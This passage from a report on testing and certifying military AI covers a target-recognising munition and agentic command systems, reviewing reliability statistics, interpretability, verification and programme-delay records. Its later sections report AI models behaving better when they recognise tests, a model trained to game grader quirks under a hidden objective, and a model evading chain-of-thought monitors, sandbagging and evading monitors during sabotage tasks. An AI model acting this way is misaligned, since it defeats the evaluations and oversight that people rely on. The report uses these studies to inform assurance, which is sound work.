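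A good track record provides some grounds for expecting the next update to be harmless, but not very strong ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a developer whose method has succeeded in all n of its uses so far. Someone who starts with no opinion should then expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight harmless updates, the probability that the ninth will be harmless is 90%. The remaining 10% is twice the 5% threshold that testers usually use. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused.

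Regression tests can provide better grounds. A computer can run the old and new recognisers on the same recorded flights and measure the fraction on which they decide differently. The new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most that fraction, because where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If the old rate is below 1% and the two versions differ on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights, the new rate is below about 1.1%. The comparison takes hours and requires no labelled pictures. But the bound only holds for conditions like those in the recordings, and it doesn't help where the update is supposed to change decisions. If the manufacturer retrained the recogniser to find tanks under nets, the two versions should disagree about netted tanks, and testers need new flights to find out whether the new version is right.

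Some updates leave the recogniser unchanged, such as those that alter only the autopilot. Engineers can confirm this by comparing the recogniser's files before and after the update, and the earlier flights then still count as evidence. They would also have to check that the new autopilot doesn't fly lower or bank more steeply, since the recogniser would then receive different images.

Evidence about the recogniser's internals could in principle be the best justification for pooling. If an inspector could show that the same features lead both versions to attack, her finding would also apply to scenes that nobody has recorded. It is an open question whether she could do this reliably within two weeks.

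The service could also fly more tests. At 200 flights a week, each version would get 400 flights, enough to show a rate below 1% without pooling. That may be affordable for a small munition that can land after a test and fly again. So for a 1-in-100 standard, frequent updates are largely a problem of money and range space. A 1-in-1,000 standard would take about 1,500 flights a week.

### Why the flights count for less than their number

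The arithmetic depends on each flight being an independent sample of the conditions the munition will meet in war, but test flights rarely are.

Twenty flights in the same week share the same weather, the same mud and probably the same few target vehicles, so if one goes well, the next probably will too. As a rule of thumb, survey statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within each cluster. If ρ is 0.2, then 300 flights in weekly batches of 20 count as about 63 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 4.7%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier calculations in which small departures from independence had a significant effect on reliability estimates.

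Flying ten munitions at once completes the test flights faster but adds little variety, because all ten have the same blind spots. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses warn that such machines could fail at the same time. An average of 1 wrong attack in 100 could therefore mean one mistake every few days, or a hundred in a single morning when the front reaches a town full of building sites.

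The test conditions may also leave something out. Suppose the munition makes no mistakes over soft ground, and testers fly it there 299 times. They correctly calculate from these flights, and announce with 95% confidence, that it fails at most 1% of the time. In the war, one flight in five goes over paved roads, and on one in ten of those flights it attacks an excavator. The overall failure rate is 2%, twice the announced limit, because the testers' result applied only to soft ground.

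They could fix this by testing on each kind of ground as often as it will occur in the war. But Sparrow and colleagues think that testers of autonomous systems will usually not know how often each situation occurs, even without an enemy. They conclude that tests which treat the system as a black box cannot establish that its decisions are dependable, and that testers need to see how it reaches them. They make an exception for simple systems such as anti-lock brakes, which react to a few sensor readings. The munition probably doesn't qualify, because each picture from its one camera contains millions of pixel values.

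Testers can run many more trials in simulation. After 100,000 simulated missions without a failure, they can claim a failure rate below 3 in 100,000, but only in the simulator. If they check the simulator against 40 live flights and it predicts the munition's decisions correctly every time, they can conclude only, by the same formula, that the simulator is wrong on fewer than 7.2% of flights. Without other reasons to trust the simulator, such as well-tested physics, the 100,000 missions therefore add little to what the 40 flights already showed.

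The enemy also changes p. Once he learns to fool the recogniser, the failure rate can rise from 1% to nearly 100% overnight. Testers can hire a team to play the enemy and try to fool the munition. This is well worth doing, but the result depends partly on how inventive the team is.

The flights can still support a certificate for open farmland with soft ground, against vehicles that the enemy has not yet disguised. A commander may find such a certificate too narrow to be useful, and somebody has to notice when it no longer applies.

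### Software that must almost never fail

The best-known results on the limits of testing come from civil aviation and similar fields. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers with a single copy would wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

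Butler and Finelli then examine two possible shortcuts. In the first, developers record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, and extrapolate. For one program in an experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. To reach the aviation standard, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in test data from a command-and-control system. The average time between failures less than quadrupled while total test time grew almost twelvefold, because the bugs that cause the most frequent failures show up first.

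The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, then two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This also counts against relying on a second neural network to check the munition's first one.

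These results don't rule out certifying the munition by testing, though opponents of that approach could cite them. Butler and Finelli describe anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours as having low reliability, and tests can measure reliability at that level. A munition that makes one mistake in 1,000 half-hour flights fails once in 500 hours, so tests can check even the stricter of the two standards, at least if the munition stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. A simple, conservative design may malfunction less, but the enemy can defeat it more easily.

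A modest standard for each flight can still be inadequate for an army that launches thousands of munitions. Suppose it plans 10,000 flights and wants a 95% chance that none of them ends in an attack on a hospital. Testers would need about 584,000 clean flights to show this with 95% confidence, which at 20 a week would take some 560 years. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that makes the same point more directly. If software has run for a time t₀ without failure, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

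t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count flights instead of hours, a system that has completed 299 flights without failure has an even chance of completing the next 299 without failure, but only about a 3% chance of doing so for the next 10,000.

Other industries have had to work around this. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Sparrow and colleagues note that testing could never show that an explosive's chance of catastrophic failure is below one in a million, or even one in ten million, so armed forces rely on analysis to establish such low rates before fielding it. For the munition, a stored map that rules out hospitals as targets would probably protect them better than any feasible number of extra test flights.

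### Giving credit for other evidence

Officials usually know more about a weapon than its test results show. With Bayesian statistics, they can use that knowledge to set a starting belief about the failure rate, then revise it after each test flight. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the starting belief, and a manufacturer will choose one that favors its weapon.

Salako and Muhammad develop a more cautious version. The assessor states only beliefs she has strong evidence for, and the method calculates the worst result consistent with them. Suppose that, before any flight tests, she has reason to be 90% sure that the munition makes at most 1 mistake in 1,000 flights, and she makes no claim about the other 10%. The method then gives at least an 81% chance that the next 100 flights will be free of mistakes. This minimum rises to 86% after 40 test flights without a mistake, and to 89%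 after 299.

The worst case after 40 flights is that the munition belongs to the other 10% and makes a mistake on about 1.4% of flights. It would then pass 40 test flights more often than not, but would make at least one mistake in about three out of four runs of 100 flights. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no opinion and sees 40 clean flights can give the next 100 only a 29% chance of being clean. Most of the assessor's confidence therefore comes from her initial 90%, so how she arrived at it matters a great deal.

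Salako and Muhammad mention evidence from long successful use in other settings, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. A retrained recogniser offers less of this evidence, because its earlier successes belong to earlier versions and nobody can read its weights like ordinary code. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) points to work by Littlewood and colleagues on a system that replaces an older one, as happens in the munition every two weeks. Inspecting the network might also help, but it is unclear how an assessor should get from "I found no feature for track marks" to a figure of 90%.

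Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from combining different kinds of evidence, because past successes rarely justify a very strong starting belief. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory was a little more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that assessors can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

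### Systems that plan, remember and delegate

The munition has one narrow task. The Pentagon is also buying agentic AI systems, which plan their own steps toward a goal, consult databases and other software, keep a memory, and hand tasks to other AI agents. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing".

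In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them.

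| Group | What testers assume | What an agentic system does |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each | Invents new combinations of actions |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | Chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | Gains tools and agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Builds each step on the last, so small differences grow |
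| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Changes as its memory fills, with no new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Passes messages between agents that no tester wrote |
| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and step in | Acts too fast, and on too many things, for one person to check |

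One of their examples is a system that tracks the ships around a naval task group. It stores both what its sensors detected and what it inferred, and passes both to the next watch without marking which is which. After a month its memory may have changed how it behaves, but the software version is the same, so no rule requires a new test. The munition is easier to handle in this respect because its manufacturer announces each update.

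Richard and colleagues trace the problem to the assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Even if the claims are sensible and the test results accurate, the argument fails if the system in service no longer resembles the one testers examined. The people running a programme can then meet every procedural requirement without knowing how the system will behave.

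They derive ten claims that an assurance case could make for the first three groups. They leave out supervisability because it depends on studies of human operators. In their view, the published record does not support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave. They think some narrower claims could hold up once the methods mature:

- **A limited mission.** The system is trusted for one stated role under stated conditions, much as a self-driving car is approved for certain roads and weather. This is harder in war because the enemy helps decide the conditions.
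- **Sound steps.** Testers check how the system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. They can use another AI model as the judge, but such judges are easy to mislead. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised a judge's false positives by up to 90%.
- **Enforced limits.** Software checks each high-consequence action against written rules before it happens, like the monitor on the munition. A commander's goal in plain language is usually too vague for such a check, so this mostly covers outer limits.
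- **Known variation.** Testers repeat the same task many times from the same starting memory and record how much the results differ. Later changes in behaviour then stand out from the usual variation.

Tests of single agents can miss faults that appear only when agents work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. They suggest reopening the approval of the whole system whenever an agent joins or leaves.

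Some of the evidence can only come from use, so they regard fielding as a decision that officials have to keep making, and they would give the evidence an expiry date. Two of their suggestions would also suit the munition. Engineers could keep a frozen copy of the approved version and run live inputs through it to see where the current version's decisions now differ. Officials could also agree in advance on a limited range of changes that need no new approval, as American regulators do for medical devices.

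The study has considerable limits, most of which it acknowledges. It relies on public documents, so secret programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, and formal guidance is weak evidence of what testers do in practice. It infers the weaknesses from descriptions of the systems and methods, without testing an agentic system. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The study also draws on conversations with about a dozen experts found through personal contacts. It is therefore better evidence that the published methods have gaps than that any particular system is unsafe.

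The study also excludes classical machine learning, which presumably includes a recogniser that only sorts pictures. Some of the same assumptions are still doubtful for the munition, especially that testers know the inputs in advance and that old evidence stays valid, but the evidence for this is the flight arithmetic and the track marks rather than this study.

OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that some frontier models behave better when they recognise a test, so their test results may overstate how well they behave in use. This is a problem for agents built on such models, but not for weapons like the munition, whose recogniser has no concept of a test.

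## Whether internal behaviour can be read well enough, and how fast

Inspectors could try to fill gaps left by flight tests by looking inside the recogniser. With today's methods, a small team can probably check a specific suspicion about a neural network within days, for example that it relies on track marks. Nobody can yet show that a network large enough to read camera images has no other unexpected behaviour, so a rule requiring a full account of internal behaviour would keep every weapon with a learned recogniser out of service. Requiring answers to a few stated questions instead might add little delay. These conclusions are a judgement, because the experiments behind them mostly used language models or small test networks rather than weapons.

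### Maps of the pixels that mattered

The shading tool that misled the investigator in the earlier example draws what researchers call a saliency map. In the simplest version, a computer

1. shows the network a picture and notes its score S for "tank";
2. calculates for each pixel xᵢ how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, which is the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ;
3. colours the picture according to the size of these derivatives.

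A popular alternative, GradCAM, calculates the derivatives for the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, so it produces a coarser map. Both methods take a fraction of a second per picture on an ordinary graphics card. Most of the work is looking at the maps and deciding what they mean.

A saliency map meant to explain a network's output should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and redrew the maps each time. A network with random weights cannot recognise what is in an image, so its map should look nothing like the original. Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. Maps from plain derivatives and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the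 test.

With two further methods, the outline of the bird stayed visible after the training of several layers had been undone, although the scores showing which pixels counted for or against the answer had changed. The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided BackProp still highlighted parts of the picture that a person would find plausible. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar images.

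This shows how the developers' shading could have convinced the investigator, since a method that mainly traces edges will outline a tank no matter what the recogniser responds to.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that some of these conclusions may reflect the experimental tasks more than the methods. Some maps may therefore be useful after all, but the objection doesn't give officials a reason to trust them, because Yona and Greenfeld also think that nobody has a good way to evaluate saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them, as the munition's recogniser must.

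Some weapons find targets by radar instead of a camera. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that map methods designed for ordinary photographs often explain radar recognisers poorly, because radar forms images differently, and proposes a map designed for radar. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) is another attempt to make radar target recognition easier to interpret.

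A certificate could use a saliency map to support the claim that, in a given picture, the score depended more on one region than on another. The map doesn't establish what about the region mattered. If it highlights a vehicle's hull, the recogniser might be responding to the hull's shape or to the shadow beneath it. A developer can get stronger evidence by painting out the track marks in 500 pictures and counting how many detections disappear. This tests behaviour and doesn't require looking inside the network, but a map can suggest what to paint out.

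### Probes and feature dictionaries

Each layer of the recogniser turns a picture into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the picture from these numbers. To check for track marks, a researcher would collect several hundred pictures with track marks and several hundred similar ones without. She would run them through the recogniser, save the activations from one layer, and fit a probe to predict which pictures contain track marks. If the probe also works on new pictures, that layer contains information about track marks.

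The recogniser may still not use the information. To find out, the researcher removes it and counts the detections that are left. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction that the probe found, scaled to length one, she replaces h with

h − (w · h) w

and lets the rest of the network continue from there. If the recogniser then finds 20 tanks in 100 instead of 95, it probably relies on track marks. She should also remove some random directions, since any interference might confuse the network. The computing takes minutes, but collecting suitable pictures could take days.

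A probe can only answer a question that someone thought to ask, and nobody thought to ask about white rings on turrets. Feature dictionaries are meant to help with this. The usual kind, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the activations as a sum

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations (an entry in the dictionary), and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current picture. The dictionary has many more entries than h has numbers, but training penalises the use of many entries at once, so most of the f are zero for any one picture. A person or another AI model then looks at the pictures that activate each entry most strongly and gives it a name. Ideally, one entry would turn out to mean "track marks" and another "white ring".

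Dictionaries fell short of these hopes in one careful comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on a language model's activations, some using dictionary entries and others using the raw activations with five standard methods. They then tested whether a practitioner who picks the probe that does best on a validation set would get better final results with dictionary probes among the choices.

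When good data were plentiful, this practitioner chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Dictionary probes also brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce, lopsided or partly mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test material differed from the training material, for example because it was in another language, they did worse than plain logistic regression. These eight tasks most resemble the munition's move from soft ground to a paved town.

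The names of the entries helped somewhat. For a probe meant to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight most useful entries responded to materials for scientific experiments, which is the same kind of mistake as relying on track marks. Keeping only the most relevant entry slightly improved the probe on the changed material. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also expose misleading patterns and bad labels in the data. They don't rule out that dictionaries are useful elsewhere, and they didn't study vision networks.

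If the recogniser's dictionary had 10,000 entries and an analyst spent five minutes on each, going through it by hand would take her about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. Ten analysts could finish between two updates. An AI model could name the entries much faster, as one did in the experiment, but someone would still have to check the names.

Probes and dictionaries can support the claim that a recogniser has a feature for track marks and that removing it eliminates most detections. They provide much weaker support for the claim that the recogniser has no feature for white rings, because the dictionary may have missed such a feature or merged it with something else, or the feature may have a label that makes it look harmless.

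### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing studies how a network builds its answer out of simpler features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example from an image classifier, a car detector that combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The detector's weights show that it responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Finding a similar circuit for tanks in the munition, built from detectors for tracks, hull and turret, would be reassuring.

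They also found neurons that responded to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An inspector who found a neuron in the recogniser that responds to gun barrels would therefore have to check what else activates it.

Most circuit tracing is now done on language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of a model with a more readable substitute built from features. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones, discarded the weak links, and drew the rest as a diagram. They then tested the diagram by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its answer changed as predicted.

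Explainability does not guarantee knowledge of internal behaviour, because a model's explanation of its answer can be wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each diagram took three hours, tracing 300 of the munition's decisions to attack would take one person more than five months, and most of the diagrams might still be unclear. This estimate applies a figure for language models to a vision system, so it could be far too high or far too low.

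A traced circuit can support a claim about a single decision, for example that the munition dived on an excavator because of the marks behind it. That could be very valuable to an accident investigator. But a certificate must cover decisions the munition has not made yet, and a circuit traced in one picture supports claims about those only if the same circuit also operates in many other pictures.

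### Blind audits

These experiments show what a method can find when researchers know roughly what to look for, but an inspector usually doesn't know that. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tried to reproduce the inspector's situation. They trained a language model to exploit quirks in the automated grader that scores models during training. For example, the grader supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had about three days to find and explain any worrying behaviour in the model.

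Three teams found the hidden objective using a mixture of feature dictionaries, searches of the training data and cleverly designed conversations with the model. The fourth team failed, but it could only talk to the model and had neither its weights nor its training data.

This is probably the most encouraging result for people who want inspection, because the teams found an unknown flaw within days. But the experiment was small, and even ignoring the teams' unequal access, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. The planted objective also affected many of the model's answers, whereas a recogniser that goes wrong only when a white ring is present gives inspectors much less to notice.

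The searches of training data suggest that looking through the subcontractor's 50,000 photographs would be a useful precaution. At two seconds per photograph, one person would finish in about 28 hours, and might well notice that some of the vehicles labelled as tractors have turrets. Officials could also test their inspectors by giving them recognisers with planted flaws. If the inspectors found the flaw in 20 out of 20, the formula for clean flights would put their miss rate below 14%, though only for flaws like the planted ones.

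### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, checks these steps and raises an alarm if they mention, for example, breaking a rule. Developers test such monitors by telling a model to misbehave without getting caught and counting how often the monitor flags it. This method doesn't require examining the network's internal computations and is easy to automate, but running a monitor continuously takes a lot of computing.

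Monitoring a model's written reasoning only works if the model writes down what matters. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. Findings from September 2026 support the concern about fragility. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to deliberately do badly on tests, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

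The Stack quotes the model card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline extends beyond very short answers. Forkast reports that the model's control over its own reasoning rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. It links the decline in monitorability to a design in which the model does more of its processing in internal loops that are hard to read. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention that design.

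OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

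None of this helps with the munition, because its recogniser produces no text. It could help with agents that plan operations or advise commanders, such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network. A certificate for such an agent might include the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitor caught. Testers would have to measure that share again for each new model, since it can fall from one release to the next. The January strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days.

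### Proofs about outputs

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than any of these methods without explaining how the network decides. A verification tool uses the network's weights to search for either a proof that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated range, or a counterexample.

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a switch, called a ReLU, which turns a number z into max(0, z). If every switch is fixed on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with 91 digits, so verification tools calculate bounds to rule out most of them.

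Suppose a tiny network computes h = max(0, 2a − b) and then the score s = 3h − 1, where the input a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so h always equals 2a − b, and s lies between 0.5 and 2.3. This proves that the score is positive for every allowed input without testing any of them. If the range of 2a − b had included zero, a verification tool would have split the problem into two cases, one where h = 2a − b and one where h = 0, and checked both.

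The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had explored replacing its lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that fit into three megabytes. Each network has 300 switches and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong answer in a case they had not tried.

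Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. They took more than five hours of computing to prove that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A second property held for 41 of the 45 networks, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. Another property failed because a network disagreed with the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. One property failed for 35 networks, but the engineers decided the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The successful checks took about ten days of computing in total.

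Tools have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, in July 2026, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, finding either a proof or a counterexample for every case. Each tool ran on a single rented cloud machine, with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

| Network | Size | Cases settled by the best tool |
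|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 weights, 6 inputs | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for taxiing aircraft | 203,000 weights, 4 inputs | 60 of 60 |
| Traffic sign recogniser | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Simplified object detector | pictures of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million weights, 150,528 inputs | 18 of 18 |

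Proofs about small learned controllers are therefore practical today. If a network like these steered the munition's dive, engineers could probably prove within minutes of each update that it never commands a bank of more than 45 degrees. The taxiing aircraft's network, however, has only four inputs because its designers attached a picture generator that stands in for the camera. Its proof is reliable only to the extent that the generator's pictures match what the camera would see.

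The results for image networks look impressive, especially those for VGG-16, but each case concerns one picture and small changes to it. Researchers call a network locally robust at picture x, with margin δ, if it gives the same label to every picture x′ for which

|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i

For the munition, a tool might prove that changing the pixels in a stored picture by one brightness level in 255 never stops the system from detecting the tank. A net over the turret, frost on the ground or a view from the other side changes the pixels far more than that. Tools can check larger changes, but only if someone can describe them mathematically, and nobody can write a formula for all pictures of a tank.

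Real cameras also produce larger pictures than most of these networks accept. The competition included one network with 1.2 million inputs, about the number in a 640 by 640 pixel colour picture. The tools found counterexamples in all six of that network's cases and did not prove the required property in any of them.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then becomes less accurate. In one group of networks from the competition, the standard version classified 83.5% of small test pictures correctly, and a tool could prove 66% both correct and robust to changes of two brightness levels. For changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An army is unlikely to accept a recogniser that is wrong about four times in ten in exchange for such proofs.

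Verification tools also have bugs. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer for the winning tool, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for the last. One tool claimed to have proved all 200 cases in a set of image tests, while the overall winner claimed 123. The designers of that set had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so there was no way to tell from the results whether the extra proofs were right. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Until then, an official could ask for agreement between two tools with different authors.

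An AI model, Claude, wrote almost all of the second-place tool over two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from the tool. This suggests AI could also make inspection cheaper, although the Pentagon's new software rules would treat the tool's code as unverified.

### Language models and weapons

Most of the recent research on internal behaviour is on language models, but most weapons need networks for vision or control. The dictionary experiment, the hidden-objective study, the newer circuit tracing and the work on written reasoning all used language models. There are saliency maps, the early circuits work and some work on radar images for vision, and proofs about small networks for control. A programme manager who wants a tested procedure for a camera recogniser will find much less than they might expect from the volume of research.

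The munition's recogniser should be easier to inspect in some ways. It is probably hundreds of times smaller than the nine-billion-weight language model in the dictionary experiment, and it performs only one task. An inspector can also edit a picture more cleanly than a sentence, for example by removing a shadow and changing nothing else. But the recogniser's features may be harder to label, because a texture that a vision network responds to may have no name, whereas text features often correspond to words, which lets language models help label them.

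DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was an early attempt to make explanations useful to soldiers and analysts. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, but only on tasks that were hard enough, and the effort of understanding them could make people perform worse. The programme found no single kind of explanation that suited everyone. These results are relevant to the design of operators' screens, but they mostly concern how people react to explanations rather than what the networks did.

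Newer DARPA programmes are closer to formal proof. AI Quantified aims to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning combines neural networks with explicit rules and helped fund the research behind the 2026 verification competition report. Neither programme seems to have produced a public procedure that an official could apply to a target recogniser. The interpretability programme that the White House recommended in 2025 would have to start largely from methods developed for other purposes.

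### What inspectors could learn about the munition

The times below assume five experienced people who have the recogniser's weights, its training pictures and a few graphics cards. These times are judgements based on the experiments above and on how much of the work is routine.

| Question about the recogniser | Method | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rely on track marks, shadows or another named suspect? | Edited pictures, probes, removing features | Two weeks |
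| Does the new version rely on them more than the old one? | The same checks, repeated | Hours, once the pictures exist |
| Did someone mislabel many training pictures? | Looking through them | Two weeks |
| Can a tiny change in brightness hide a tank in a stored picture? | Verification tools | Two weeks to look for counterexamples; proofs only for small pictures |
| Why did it attack this excavator? | Circuit tracing, edited pictures | Two weeks, with perhaps an even chance of a clear answer |
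| Which features drive most of its detections on familiar ground? | Feature dictionary, circuit tracing | Six months, with gaps |
| Does it have a trigger such as the white ring? | All of these | Six months may find one |
| Is it free of hidden triggers? | None | Not possible today |
| Will it always tell a tank from an ambulance? | None, since nobody can define either in pixels | Not possible today |
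| How often will it fail in the town? | Flights in the town | Not possible by inspection |

Questions that take six months to answer are poorly suited to a recogniser that is updated every fortnight. By the time inspectors had catalogued its main features, the manufacturer would have released 13 new versions, and retraining may have rearranged those features. The service could freeze the recogniser for half a year, but that would give the enemy months to learn how to fool it. Inspectors could instead study one version thoroughly and use the results to extend the list of suspects they check in every update. That seems a better use of the six months, although they could still miss a flaw that appears only in a later version.

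The two-week questions need not delay anything, because inspectors can work on them while testers fly the new version. If the inspectors find on the third day that detections drop sharply without track marks, the testers can fly the remaining tests over a paved road.

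## What testing has cost in time, and what haste has cost

When Hegseth calls delay the greater risk, he assumes that certification causes a good part of the delay. People who want more evidence assume that weapons fielded without it have done serious harm. Both are claims about the past, so records can partly settle them. The records on delay are quite good, at least for large programmes, but those on haste consist of a few incidents, the best known of which happened more than twenty years ago.

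### Why American programmes run late

In 2011 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, commissioned an independent review of 40 major programmes with significant delays. Testing had delayed only seven of them, according to Military Periscope (2011). ExecutiveGov quotes a memo on the results: "in no case was a testing problem a principal cause of delay". *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reports that defects found in tests held up 37 of the 40 programmes, and for much longer than the testing itself did.

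Three years later, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) produced a larger review, *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), which covers 115 programmes that had slipped by six months to 15 years. Most were delayed for several reasons, so the counts for each reason add up to more than 115.

| Reason for delay | Programmes | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found in tests | 87 | 76% |
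| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Conduct of the tests | 26 | 23% |

All 26 programmes in the last row also had some other problem. Sixteen of them belonged to the Navy, which often had no ship or target available for the test. More ships, ranges and targets would shorten such delays without lowering any standard. Operational tests also found defects in 17 programmes whose developmental tests had found none. Without operational testing, soldiers and sailors would probably have discovered those defects in use.

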